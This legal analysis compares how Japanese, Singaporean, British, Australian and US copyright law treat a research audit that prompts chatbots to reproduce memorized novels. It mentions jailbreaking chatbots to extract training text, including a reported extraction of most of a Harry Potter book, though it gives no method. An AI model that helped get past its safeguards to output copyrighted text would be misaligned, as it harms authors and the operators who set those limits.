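Japan's main exception for data analysis depends on why someone uses a work. Article 30-4 of the *Copyright Act* (1970), in the government's Japanese Law Translation database, allows anyone to use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses nor to let someone else enjoy them. A university, a newspaper and a commercial audit firm therefore face the same test. Unlike the EU exceptions, Article 30-4 has no lawful access condition and no opt-out. However, it does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and how the person uses it.

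The article lists three examples: testing recording technology, data analysis, and computer processing in which no human perceives the work's expression. It defines data analysis as "extraction, comparison, classification, or other statistical analysis" of the words, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works or a large volume of data. "Extraction" here means picking out elements of a text. A novel's copyright owner could object that one novel is not a large number of works, much as the photographer's lawyer did in the LAION case in Germany. The objection matters less in Japan because the exception also covers "any other case" in which the work is not used for enjoyment.

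The main official guidance on how the exception applies to AI is *AI と著作権に関する考え方について*, known in English as the General Understanding on AI and Copyright. A legal subcommittee of Japan's Council for Cultural Affairs published it in March 2024, when there were hardly any court rulings on generative AI. It does not bind the courts. The committee explains that readers pay for a work to enjoy its expression, so using it for another purpose does not ordinarily deprive the owner of payment.

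Japan adopted its first text-mining exception in 2009, before any other country, according to Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor who sat on the committee. The current, wider article took effect in 2019. Policymakers had considered an open-ended rule like American fair use but chose a set of narrower exceptions, graded by how much harm each kind of use might do to copyright owners.

### What counts as enjoyment

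The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers copyright in Japan, asks whether an act aims at "satisfying the intellectual and mental desire of the viewer" through viewing the work, as translated in AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection*. The imaginary team's intellectual desire is to learn about a company's training data, and reading the novel would not satisfy it.

The Agency's examples are more helpful to auditors than its definition. They come from its 2019 guidance, *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方*, and SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre, lists them in a table. In one, a researcher copies texts to study how the spelling of a particular Japanese word has changed. An auditor does something similar at step 4, examining an author's exact words only to learn a fact about them. The example also suggests that a team member may read the transcripts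 to check the software's work without losing the exception.

Another example concerns the objection that anyone could enjoy the chatbot's output. A manufacturer developing a printer for art reproductions may make test copies of a painting. It wants the copies to be as faithful as possible, and anyone in the laboratory could admire them, but their purpose is to test the printer. By the same reasoning, a long and accurate passage of a novel can be a test result even though someone could enjoy reading it.

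The team's statement that it did not use the book for enjoyment would not be enough, because under the General Understanding a court would also consider how the team used the text and how it came to do so. As in the EU, a written protocol and a restricted server would support the team's claim. Recovering far more of the novel than the research question requires would weaken that claim, and might also exceed "the extent considered necessary".

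### When analysis and enjoyment coexist

In the committee's view, Article 30-4 does not apply if even one of a person's purposes is enjoyment, even if the person is also doing serious analysis. Its examples include a developer that deliberately overtrains a model so that it will output the works it was trained on, and a company that builds a database for retrieval-augmented generation, intending its chatbot to reproduce expression from the articles in it. Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* describes the committee's view as the prevailing one in Japanese practice, though some lawyers disagree.

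Three Japanese newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi, sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025. Their suits concern articles that Perplexity fetches from the web, so they are more likely to test the guidance on retrieval than to produce a ruling on memorized text.

The General Understanding's passage on prompts is harder for auditors. It says that typing a work into a generative model is ordinarily data analysis, because the model analyses the prompt in order to respond. But if the user enters a work in order to generate something similar to it, the committee considers that the user also has an enjoyment purpose, and the exception does not apply. Read literally, this seems to cover step 2 of the audit, where the team enters the opening of a novel hoping to get the rest of it back.

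The novel's copyright owner could reasonably argue that the exception does not cover the audit. In all these examples, the committee treats an intention to output a work's creative expression as an intention that someone enjoy it. The auditor intends to output the novel's creative expression, so on this view the auditor's reasons for doing so are irrelevant.

The better reading is that the committee was describing what people usually want. Someone who feeds a picture into an image generator to get a similar one normally means to use the result as a picture. An auditor doesn't, and the exception depends on whether the purpose is enjoyment, not on whether the output is similar. If deliberately producing recognizable expression were enough to show that purpose, a printer manufacturer making test copies of artworks would also fail the test, yet the committee cites such copies as a permitted use.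 Still, a team that relied on this argument would be asking a court to read an official document against its most natural wording.

The lawyer Matsushita (2025) goes further in the team's favour. *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について*, on applying the article to machine learning, argues that a use meeting the definition of data analysis cannot have an enjoyment purpose, even if its aim is to output expression. On this view, owners should pursue the people who generate infringing copies rather than challenge the training. The first point would help an auditor at step 4, but the second points towards liability at step 3, where the team generates the copy. Matsushita also relies on the fact that no human perceives the works during training, which is not true of an audit if someone reads the transcripts.

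### The team as the copier

The General Understanding starts from the assumption that a person who uses AI as a tool is responsible for what it produces, whereas the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's replies. Infringement in Japan requires that the new text resemble an earlier one and that its maker relied on that earlier text. A user who knows a novel and prompts for it has relied on it, so both conditions are easy to prove against an audit team.

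The company may also be liable. The committee thought this more likely if the model frequently produces infringing text, or if the company knows the model is likely to do so and does nothing to prevent it. Liability is less likely if the company has taken precautions and a user sets out to obtain a copy. A team that jailbreaks a chatbot would therefore find it difficult to blame the company, and would need Article 30-4 to cover the copy made at step 3.

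Japanese law could still apply if the chatbot runs on foreign servers. The committee lists several facts that make this more likely, including that a service sends output containing existing works to users in Japan. A team in Tokyo can probably rely on the Japanese exception for the same reason that the owner can bring a claim under Japanese law.

The committee's approach also affects how useful an audit is as evidence. If a model very often reproduces works it was trained on, a court may infer that the developer trained it for that purpose, which would defeat the developer's reliance on Article 30-4. But the committee would not draw this inference where the copies appear because users deliberately asked for them. Hundreds of requests to continue a novel would therefore be weak evidence of the developer's intent, and auditors would need a separate test of how often ordinary prompts produce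 copies.

The committee took a position between those of the London and Munich courts on whether a model is itself a copy. It thought that a trained model usually is not a copy of its training data, but might be one if it produces similar text with high probability. If an open-weight model is a copy, Article 30-4 would give a university that downloads it more protection than the EU's research exception would, because the university would only have to show that it downloaded the model to study it, not that it had lawful access to each memorized novel.

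### Harm to the owner

Even without an enjoyment purpose, the team must satisfy the proviso. According to the General Understanding, this depends on whether a use conflicts with the market for the work or blocks a future sales channel. The standard example is a database sold for data analysis. Copying it for analysis without paying deprives the owner of the kind of sale it was made for.

A reference copy of one paperback raises no such difficulty, because novelists do not sell their books for comparison with chatbot output. An audit of newspaper articles is riskier. Some publishers sell machine-readable access to their archives for text mining, and the committee thought that the proviso could apply to someone who scrapes the articles from the public website instead. It thought the proviso could also apply to a developer who gets around a publisher's block on AI crawlers when the publisher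 appears to be preparing a database for text mining for sale, though not all members agreed.

The committee found it difficult to read the Act as letting owners remove works from the exception just by objecting. A notice on a novel's copyright page reserving it from data mining would therefore not stop a journalist from mining it in Japan, though it could under Article 4 of the EU directive.

The law is less settled on pirated copies. Nothing in Article 30-4 excludes them, whereas the separate exception for private copying expressly excludes most knowing downloads of infringing text. But the committee strongly urged AI companies not to collect data from sites they know to be pirate sites, and some members thought that knowingly doing so made the proviso more likely to apply. A university that could have bought the book would probably not be treated more leniently.

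### Publishing passages and sharing transcripts

Article 47-5 covers minor uses of works that accompany the results of computer processing, such as a search engine showing a line or two from each book it finds. It also covers "computerized data analysis and furnishing the results". Someone doing such analysis may reproduce parts of a published work alongside the results if the use is minor. The article sets no word limit, and whether a use is minor depends on the share of the work used, the amount and the accuracy of the display, among other things.

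A report that a chatbot reproduced 821 consecutive words, with two or three sentences quoted as an illustration, seems to qualify because the sentences accompany the result, which is the word count. Printing whole chapters would not qualify, for two reasons. Chapters are not minor, and according to the General Understanding, a use does not merely accompany the results if its main purpose is to provide the work's expression.

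Article 47-5 may not cover a small audit, however. It uses the same definition of data analysis as Article 30-4, including the large number of works or large volume of data, but has no general clause for cases outside that definition. To meet it, the team could point to the hundreds of replies it collected or include more books. The article also requires anyone relying on it to follow standards set by Cabinet Order, and it excludes the use of works that the person knows were made public unlawfully. The team should therefore quote the matching words from the published novel, not from a reply it believes is infringing.

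Quotation under Article 32 is simpler. Anyone may quote a published work for purposes such as critique or study, if the quotation follows fair practice and stays within what the purpose justifies. The team must name the source but need not show that it processed a large volume of material.

Compared with the EU exceptions, Japanese law is most permissive about sharing full transcripts. Article 30-4 permits use "in any way", which the committee reads as including transfer and online transmission, provided that nobody's purpose is enjoyment. SOFTIC notes that the Agency's 2019 examples include supplying training data to another AI developer. By analogy, the team could send complete transcripts to researchers at another university who want to rerun the comparison.

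Posting the files openly would let anyone read the novel for free. That makes it hard to deny a purpose of letting others enjoy it, and it gives the owner a strong argument under the proviso. Lawful copying at step 4 does not protect someone who later posts the files. Under Article 49, a person who uses an Article 30-4 copy to exploit the work for enjoyment counts as having reproduced it again.

These verdicts assume that the team scans a paperback it has bought and keeps its files secure:

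| Step | Verdict in Japan | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference copy | Very probably lawful | None for an ordinary novel |
| 2. Opening passage | Probably lawful | The committee's view of prompts that seek similar text |
| 3. Continuation | More likely lawful than not | The same, and the team probably counts as the copier |
| 4. Storage and comparison | Probably lawful | A court that found an enjoyment purpose at step 3 might find it here too |
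| 5a. Figures and short quotations | Lawful if the quotations are modest | Naming the source and keeping to what the study needs |
| 5b. Full transcripts for other researchers | Probably lawful | Recipients must use them for checking |
| 5c. Full transcripts posted openly | Probably unlawful | Readers could enjoy them in place of the novel |

### Contracts that forbid what Article 30-4 permits

Article 30-4 does not override contract terms that forbid the uses it permits. If the chatbot's terms forbid extraction, the team can still raise the exception against the novelist, who is not a party to those terms. The General Understanding applies the same principle to clauses that choose a governing law. Such clauses bind the company and its user, but a copyright owner outside the contract can ignore them, and so can the user in a dispute with that owner.

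The committee did not address whether the company could enforce a ban on extraction against the user. The team's best argument would be that the ban is void under Article 90 of Japan's Civil Code, which invalidates agreements contrary to public policy. The reasoning behind the exception gives this argument some support when a copyright owner imposes the ban, as an e-book seller might on a publisher's behalf. If analysing a book does not harm the interests that copyright protects, the owner has less reason to prohibit it by contract.

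The argument is weaker against an AI company. Article 30-4 balances the interests of people who use works against those of people who own them, and the company doesn't own the novel. It would be defending its interest in its service and its secrets, which the legislature did not weigh when it wrote the exception. A Japanese team should therefore assume that the company can enforce its terms, even if every copy the team makes is lawful.

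## Computational analysis exceptions in Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore and the United Kingdom each have an exception for computer analysis of copyrighted works, and both, unlike Japan, bar contracts from overriding it. Singapore's exception is open to businesses and lets them share copies with people who want to check the results. The British exception covers only non-commercial research and forbids passing copies on, but its wording suits auditors better when they save a chatbot's output.

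### What Singapore counts as analysis

Section 243 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 defines computational data analysis through two examples. One is "using a computer program to identify, extract and analyse information or data" from a work. The other is using works as examples to improve a program, such as training image-recognition software on images. An audit fits the first example because software compares the novel with the output and produces a figure. As in Japan's Act, "extract" does not refer to memorized text.

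The definition in section 243 is not exhaustive and sets no minimum quantity, so nothing in the section supports an objection that one novel is too little to count as mining or data analysis. A copyright owner in the EU or Japan can raise that objection.

The copyright owner might instead quote the minister who introduced Singapore's copyright bill in 2021. He told Parliament that computational data analysis treats works as data points and does not use their expressive nature. An audit compares an author's exact words in their exact order, which looks like using the work's expression.

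The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) argues that the section contains no such limit. Authors express themselves through word choice and word order, so a program that had to ignore these could hardly analyse literature. The Academy, a statutory body for the legal profession, adds that Singapore's courts do not let a minister's speech override clear statutory text. The Academy was writing about AI developers, but its argument applies at least as well to auditors. The government's examples in IPOS's *Commencement of the Copyright Act* include sentiment analysis, which also depends on word choice.

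### Purpose and lawful access

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, sets the conditions for copying. Researchers must make the copy for computational data analysis or to prepare a work for it, such as by scanning a paperback, and must not use the copy for anything else. If their transcripts later become evidence in a lawsuit, the Act has a separate permitted use for judicial proceedings.

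The section does not restrict who may do the analysis or whether they may profit from it, so a newspaper or an audit firm has the same rights as a university. It also does not let owners opt out. According to the Academy, a robots.txt file has no legal force in Singapore because crawlers obey it voluntarily, and it does not count as an access control. *Coming Up in Singapore*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, called this approach much more permissive than the EU's but warned that the meaning of "lawful access" was unclear.

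In Singapore, the team must have lawful access to the "first copy", which is the material it copies from. The EU directive refers to lawful access to the work, so a European team can argue that owning the paperback gives it access to the novel in any form. That argument fails in Singapore because the team needs lawful access to each source it copies. Owning the paperback entitles the team to scan it, but not to save the chatbot's reply unless it also has lawful access to the reply.

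Under the Act's two illustrations, a user lacks lawful access if they reach the material by getting around a paywall or by breaking a database's terms of use, leaving aside any terms that section 187 makes void. If the chatbot's terms forbid extraction, the novelist could use the second illustration to argue that the team broke its contract with the AI company, therefore lacked lawful access, and so has no defence to the copyright claim.

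The team could reply that a chatbot is not a database, or that section 187 voids the term. It could also cite the Academy's doubts about the illustration. Under Singapore law, a statutory illustration cannot widen the rule it illustrates, and the Academy thinks a breach of contract alone does not make access unlawful. But the chief legal counsel of Singapore's Intellectual Property Office accepted the illustration as written in Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore’s Copyright Act 2021 a game changer*, so the team should not count on winning this point.

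The Academy also recommends closing the gap it found by amending the Act so that anyone who gets access in breach of a contract lacks lawful access. Void terms would again be disregarded. The change would make the chatbot's terms a greater legal risk for auditors, because the proposed wording covers any contract, not only the terms of a database.

A later dispute with the company should matter less. In the Academy's view, the team needs lawful access at the time it copies, so it could keep analysing its saved output after the company closed the team's account.

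### When the chatbot's reply is itself infringing

Section 244 also restricts copying from an infringing copy. The exception still applies if the person does not know the first copy infringes. For material from a "flagrantly infringing online location", the person must also have had no reasonable way of knowing this. A Singapore team that took its reference copy from Books3 would almost certainly fail this test, because the collection is notorious. Someone who knows a copy infringes may use it only if the use is necessary for a purpose the government has prescribed.

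If a Singapore court agreed with the Munich court that a company infringes when its chatbot reproduces a protected text, the chatbot's reply would be an infringing copy. A general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to count as a flagrantly infringing location, so the team would lose the exception for saving the reply only if it actually knew the copy was infringing.

When the audit starts, the team does not know whether the model has memorized the novel. Even a successful extraction does not reveal whether the company had a licence, and the team cannot be sure how a Singapore court would classify the reply. The team may strongly suspect infringement, but the Act treats what people know differently from what they could reasonably have known.

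The team's position weakens if the novel's owner writes to say that the company never had a licence, or if a court rules that the same model unlawfully reproduces the same book. Because the Act treats storing a copy as making one, an owner could argue that the team must stop keeping transcripts it saved before it learned of the problem. The team could reply by citing the Academy's view that lawful access depends on the time of copying, although the Academy was not discussing knowledge.

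This makes the rule a poor fit for audits. It gives researchers a reason to avoid finding out about licences, even though that is what copyright owners most want to know. The government could fix this without amending the Act by prescribing memorization audits as a purpose for which people may knowingly use infringing copies.

### Sharing copies in Singapore

The team may supply its copies to others for verifying the results of its analysis, or for collaborative research or study related to the purpose of that analysis. Section 244 also covers sending the copies online and communicating a work to the public, if the team supplies it only for these purposes.

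The team could therefore send full transcripts to a peer reviewer, a co-author at another university, or the AI company if it wanted to check the findings. The team could probably also run an online archive for people who apply to verify the audit. Posting the files openly would break the condition, because anyone could download the novel just to read it.

The Academy thinks the team may also share the version of a text it prepared for analysis, since poor preparation can cause poor results. In an audit, for example, page headers left in a scan could interrupt a matching passage and lower the recall figure, and a reviewer would need the prepared file to notice this.

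Outsourcing the analysis is less legally secure. If a newspaper scans a novel and sends the file to an audit firm, the firm is doing the analysis rather than verifying it, and may not count as a research collaborator. The Academy recommends an express exception for outsourced analysis. Until Parliament adds one, the newspaper could let the firm work on the newspaper's own servers, which the Academy regards as giving access rather than supplying a copy. More simply, the firm could buy the book and scan it itself.

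A team that broke one of these conditions would lose the protection of the exception, but the owner would still have to prove infringement. The Academy notes that the breach itself is not an offence or a separate ground for a lawsuit.

### Contract terms and foreign law in Singapore

Section 187 makes a contract term void "to the extent that it purports, directly or indirectly, to exclude or restrict" computational data analysis that the Act permits. The minister explained that contracts could otherwise remove almost all of the exception's benefit. Parties can limit most of Singapore's other copyright exceptions with reasonable contract terms.

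Under this rule, the Academy says, an e-book seller cannot, for example, ban copying for computational analysis or allow it only for non-commercial purposes. A requirement to get written permission before making any copy may also be void, because it indirectly restricts the exception. A website can still forbid users from entering private areas or overloading its servers. The Academy admits that it is hard to separate terms about access from terms about copying, since people cannot copy online material they cannot access.

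Section 188 stops owners from avoiding the rule by choosing foreign law to govern the contract. Section 187 applies to "any contract term", which on its face includes an AI company's terms of service. Courts have not yet decided how far it restricts a company that does not own the novel's copyright.

The exception covers novels from nearly every country, but only copying done in Singapore. If the team sends a transcript to a collaborator in Munich, the collaborator needs a defence under German law for the copy made there.

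### The United Kingdom's section 29A

Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, added in 2014, lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for non-commercial research, to carry out "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work". The Academy thinks this wording is clearer than Singapore's definition, because "anything recorded" plainly includes the author's words. The copy must carry an acknowledgement unless this is impossible. A line at the top of the file naming the author and title should be enough.

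Section 29A, the British exception, covers analysis done solely for non-commercial research. It depends on the purpose of the research rather than where the researcher works, so an independent researcher can use it but may not be able to use the EU's research exception. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) describes the British exception as very narrow. The University of Sheffield's guide for researchers, *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, says the exception excludes any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose.

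A commercial audit firm therefore cannot use section 29A, and a newspaper probably cannot either. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's Article 4 for them to use instead. A university team would also risk losing the exception if a publisher preparing a lawsuit paid for its research, because the research may then have a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one. An ordinary research grant should not cause this problem.

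British law is more helpful at step 4, when the team saves the chatbot's reply. Section 29A requires lawful access to the work, which a team that owns the paperback already has. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains lawful access as already having the right to read the work. Section 29A also has no rule about infringing first copies, so the defence does not depend on what the team knows about the company's licences.

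A British court could still read such a rule into the section. The EU's Court of Justice did this for private copying in *ACI Adam*, and British courts still give weight to its pre-Brexit rulings. But the British court would have to go beyond the statute's wording, whereas a Singapore court would only have to decide what the team knew.

### The British bar on sharing copies

The team infringes copyright under section 29A if it transfers its copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's authorisation, with no exception for peer reviewers or co-authors at other universities. Oddly, one person may make the copy for another to analyse but may not hand it over, so the analyst presumably has to use it where it is.

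The University of Sheffield tells its researchers never to share or publish copies made for computational analysis, but says they can normally publish their code and findings. A British audit team could publish its prompts, its software and the location of every matching passage, and a reviewer who owned the novel could rerun the test. If the company withdrew the model, a reviewer would have to visit the team to inspect the saved transcripts.

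The team might be able to rely on section 29 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which permits fair dealing with a work for non-commercial research. This exception does not bar transfers, but the dealing must be fair. Sending a reviewer a few matching pages would probably be fair, especially if the reviewer owns the book, but sending a near-complete novel would be much harder to justify.

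The *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations 2014* added a contract override rule to both sections. A contract cannot prevent the copying that section 29A permits. The rule is narrower in practice than Singapore's because section 29A does not permit any sharing.

### The UK government's review

Britain has twice considered a broader exception. The first attempt, in 2022 and 2023, was for text and data mining, according to Bristows. A later plan would have let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Ministers dropped it after a campaign by musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). The plan resembled the EU's Article 4, so it would probably have covered commercial auditors too.

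In March 2026 the government announced a review of how much control creators have over their work. In a petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asked for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied on 27 August that the review would look at best practice on "input transparency", meaning disclosure of what goes into a model. It accepted that more transparency can help owners assert their rights, but did not promise a disclosure law.

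Section 29A is unchanged, and the official text of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lists no outstanding amendments to it. A review concerned with creators' control could easily lead to new duties for AI companies without making it easier for outsiders to check whether those companies comply.

### Australia, which has no such exception

Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception on 26 October 2025. The Attorney-General said this would give Australian creators certainty, in a statement quoted by the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of copyright industry groups. The debate was about AI companies, but an exception broad enough for developers could also have covered the people who audit their models.

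Australian researchers have to rely on an older exception, fair dealing for research or study. Under the Copyright Act 1968, copying one chapter or a tenth of the pages of a published book for this purpose counts as fair. Anyone who copies more must show that the copying is fair in the circumstances, which is harder if the book is on sale at an ordinary price.

A small audit could fit within the automatic limit. The team would scan a single chapter, ask the chatbot to continue from the chapter's first sentence, and stop once the team had a match long enough to prove memorization. The team could not measure how much of the novel the model had memorized, and it could still exceed the limit if the chatbot kept generating text.

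The government's position has shifted since 2025, but not in auditors' favour. According to the News Media Alliance (2026), ministers were considering whether to protect AI developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals. Neither condition would suit a university team that wants to test one book.

On 24 November 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended transparency about training data and making it easier for creators to get paid when companies train language models in Australia (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*). The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027. Four days before the committee reported, Shine Lawyers opened an investigation into a possible class action against AI developers. Its clients would have a use for memorization audits, which are harder to carry out under Australian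 law than under Singaporean or British law.

### Verdicts for the five steps

These verdicts assume that a university team does non-commercial research, has bought the paperback and keeps its files secure:

| Step | Singapore | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference copy | Very probably lawful | Very probably lawful |
| 2. Opening passage | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| 3. Continuation | Uncertain | More likely lawful than not |
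| 4. Storage and comparison | Probably lawful unless the team knows the reply infringes | Probably lawful |
| 5a. Figures and short quotations | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| 5b. Full transcripts for reviewers | Probably lawful if step 4 is | Probably unlawful without the owner's permission |
| 5c. Full transcripts posted openly | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |

Step 2 poses a slight legal problem in both countries because the team sends part of the novel to the AI company. Singapore's exception requires the recipient to be verifying the results or collaborating in the research, and the company is doing neither. The British section forbids transfers altogether. If the team sends only a sentence or two, it can instead rely on fair dealing under section 29 in Britain, or on Singapore's general fair use exception, which Legal Wires describes as flexible.

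No court in either country appears to have decided who makes the copy at step 3. If the company makes it, the team needs no exception for that copy. If the team makes it, a British team can argue that it had lawful access to the novel and made the copy for analysis. A Singapore team would also have to identify the first copy, which could only be the text memorized in the model's weights. The team would need to have lawful access to that text and not know that the text infringes copyright.

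At step 5, the British team can use the separate exception for quotation if it names the source and quotes no more than it needs. The Singapore team would rely on fair use to publish its excerpts. Section 187 does not protect fair use from contract terms, so a reasonable term could forbid the team to publish the excerpts even though copyright law allows it.

In Singapore, the same steps would be legal for a commercial audit firm as for a university. In Britain, the firm would probably infringe copyright at step 1, by scanning the novel. An international firm might therefore prefer to do the work in Singapore, but if it sent the transcripts to a client in London, the client would need permission for any copies it made there.

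## Fair use of extracted text in the United States

The United States has no exception for text and data mining, so research teams have to rely on fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists scholarship and research among the purposes that can be fair. Judges must weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used and the effect on the work's market. Universities, newspapers and audit firms can all rely on fair use, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it. But the person who copied has to prove that the use was fair, and no US court appears to have ruled on a memorization audit.

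A team that wrongly concludes its copying is fair use could owe statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work if a court finds that it infringed wilfully. University researchers have some protection, because a court must waive these damages if an employee of a non-profit educational institution reasonably believed that the copying was fair use. The waiver covers making copies but not distributing them. The copyright owner could still claim actual losses, which would be small for one scanned paperback.

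### Copying a whole book to learn about it

The most useful precedent for auditors is *Authors Guild v. Google*, decided in 2015 by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Google had scanned millions of library books without asking the copyright owners. Its search tool showed users which books contained a phrase, with a few lines of the surrounding text. The judges held that this was fair use, because the tool provided information about the books and users could not piece together enough text to replace them.

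Another appeals court reached a similar result in 2009 for Turnitin, a service that stores students' essays so that software can check later essays for copied passages. Several high school students sued over their stored essays and lost. Step 4 of the audit makes much the same comparison, but it checks a chatbot's output instead of a student's essay.

On the first factor, judges mainly consider whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The team copies a novel to measure how much of it a model has memorized, which is a clearly different purpose from that of people who buy the novel to read it. The team's non-commercial status also helps.

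The second factor favors the owner, because copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing, but it rarely decides a case. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished training a language model from building Google's search tool. He wrote that the search tool would work equally well on books full of gibberish, but a language model needs good writing to learn from. Like the search tool, an audit would work on gibberish, and probably better than on good writing, because a coincidental match would be even less likely.

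Under the third factor, a team may copy the whole novel if its purpose reasonably requires that. It usually does, because the team cannot know in advance which pages the chatbot will reproduce. The team also has an advantage over AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the same court wrote that fair use "climbs towards its zenith" when a use is possible only by borrowing from a specific work. A developer can train on a different novel, but a team can test whether a model memorized a particular novel only by using that novel.

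The fourth factor concerns lost sales, and a scan on a locked server causes none. The owner might claim that it lost the fee the team would have paid for an audit licence. Chhabria rejected a similar argument about licences for AI training, reasoning that the fourth factor would favor owners in every case if they could count the lost fee for the use in dispute.

### The missing outputs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

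Judges Alsup and Chhabria held, two days apart in June 2025, that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. Neither had to decide how the law would treat a chatbot that gave users those books.

In *Bartz*, three authors accused Anthropic of copying their books to train Claude. Judge Alsup assumed that the models had memorized the books and could recite them almost word for word. He still held that the training was fair use, including any copies inside the model that the training reasonably required. His decision is much friendlier to developers than the Munich ruling, under which memorized text in the weights infringes copyright. It also gives an American university that downloads an open-weight model for research a fair use argument that German universities lack.

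The authors suing Anthropic in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had shown users any infringing text. Judge Alsup relied heavily on this, noting that Anthropic's software filtered what users received, and wrote that infringing outputs would make it "a different case". The law firm Goodwin (2025) also concludes that the ruling leaves open whether chatbot outputs are fair use. A few months after the ruling, Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly a whole Harry Potter book from a jailbroken Claude model. Their result makes it hard to assume that a company's filters always work, though it does not prove that Alsup's record was wrong, because Harry Potter was not among the books in *Bartz*.

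In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models, and experts for both sides tried to extract the authors' books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to bring out memorized text and never got more than 50 tokens. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the model most prone to reproducing text, and conceded that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Judge Chhabria compared these results with Google's search tool, whose snippets could together show up to 16% of a book without threatening its market, and called the authors' argument about outputs a clear loser.

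If those 50 tokens were consecutive, they would meet the minimum length that memorization researchers usually accept. An auditor could have reported that the models had memorized parts of the books, but the same evidence was almost no use in court. Meta did not dispute that it had copied the books, so the judge wanted to know whether Llama's outputs could replace them. A team that wants to help copyright owners in such cases has to measure how much of a book the model outputs, preferably for an ordinary user without a jailbreak.

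Chhabria also wrote that extensive reproduction would threaten a book's market because people would read the output instead of the book. This does not count against auditors who keep the output to themselves, because the threat comes from a service that supplies the text to the public.

*Bartz* also supports making the reference copy at step 1. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Alsup held that the scans were fair because each one replaced a copy that Anthropic had paid for and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company received it. The imaginary team doesn't need to destroy its paperback. Google's scans were additional copies and were still fair because Google used them for a new purpose, and the team can make the same argument about its own scan.

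### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training rejected the fair use defense. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. ROSS built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from opinions. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions in them. The court held that ROSS infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

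The ruling offers little guidance on chatbots, because ROSS's system did not generate text and ROSS openly sold it as a rival to Westlaw. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) nonetheless calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The result is less worrying for auditors than some of the court's reasoning, which Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) describes in detail.

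ROSS argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. The court considered this a slight difference at most, since both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". An audit serves a different purpose from the novel, because the team isn't producing anything for people to read in place of the novel. An audit might serve the same purpose as the original if it copied a test set that another company sells to auditors.

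The court also rejected the argument that ROSS had copied less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's headnotes. ROSS could have written its questions from millions of court opinions that nobody owns, and used the headnotes because that was easier. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. An auditor can show that the reference copy is necessary, but would find it harder to show that extracting a complete novel was necessary if one long passage would have answered the research question.

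According to Brinsa, the court discussed in a footnote how ROSS tried to get into Westlaw. ROSS used a law firm's credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, one employee posed as a solo practitioner, and another used a student account without naming their employer. The court said this conduct counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. American judges disagree about how much it does. An audit team should therefore avoid false names and borrowed accounts, which might hurt it in a copyright case as well as in a dispute with the AI company.

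### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress, covered AI training in Part 3 of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It released a pre-publication version of this part in May 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final one. The report does not bind courts, though judges may find it persuasive.

The Office placed uses of copyrighted works for AI on a spectrum. It considered non-commercial research and analysis likely to be fair when they do not enable portions of the works to appear in outputs. It placed copying from pirate sources to generate competing content, when licences are reasonably available, at the opposite end.

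A university audit is non-commercial research, but it deliberately makes portions of a work appear in outputs, so a novel's owner could cite the Office's condition against the audit team. The better reading is that the Office was writing about people who build models, and was worried that a model trained for research might later supply books to the public. An auditor only tests whether the model can already do this. Still, the report supports the comparison at step 4 more clearly than the request at step 3.

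### Pirated copies, posted transcripts and paid experts

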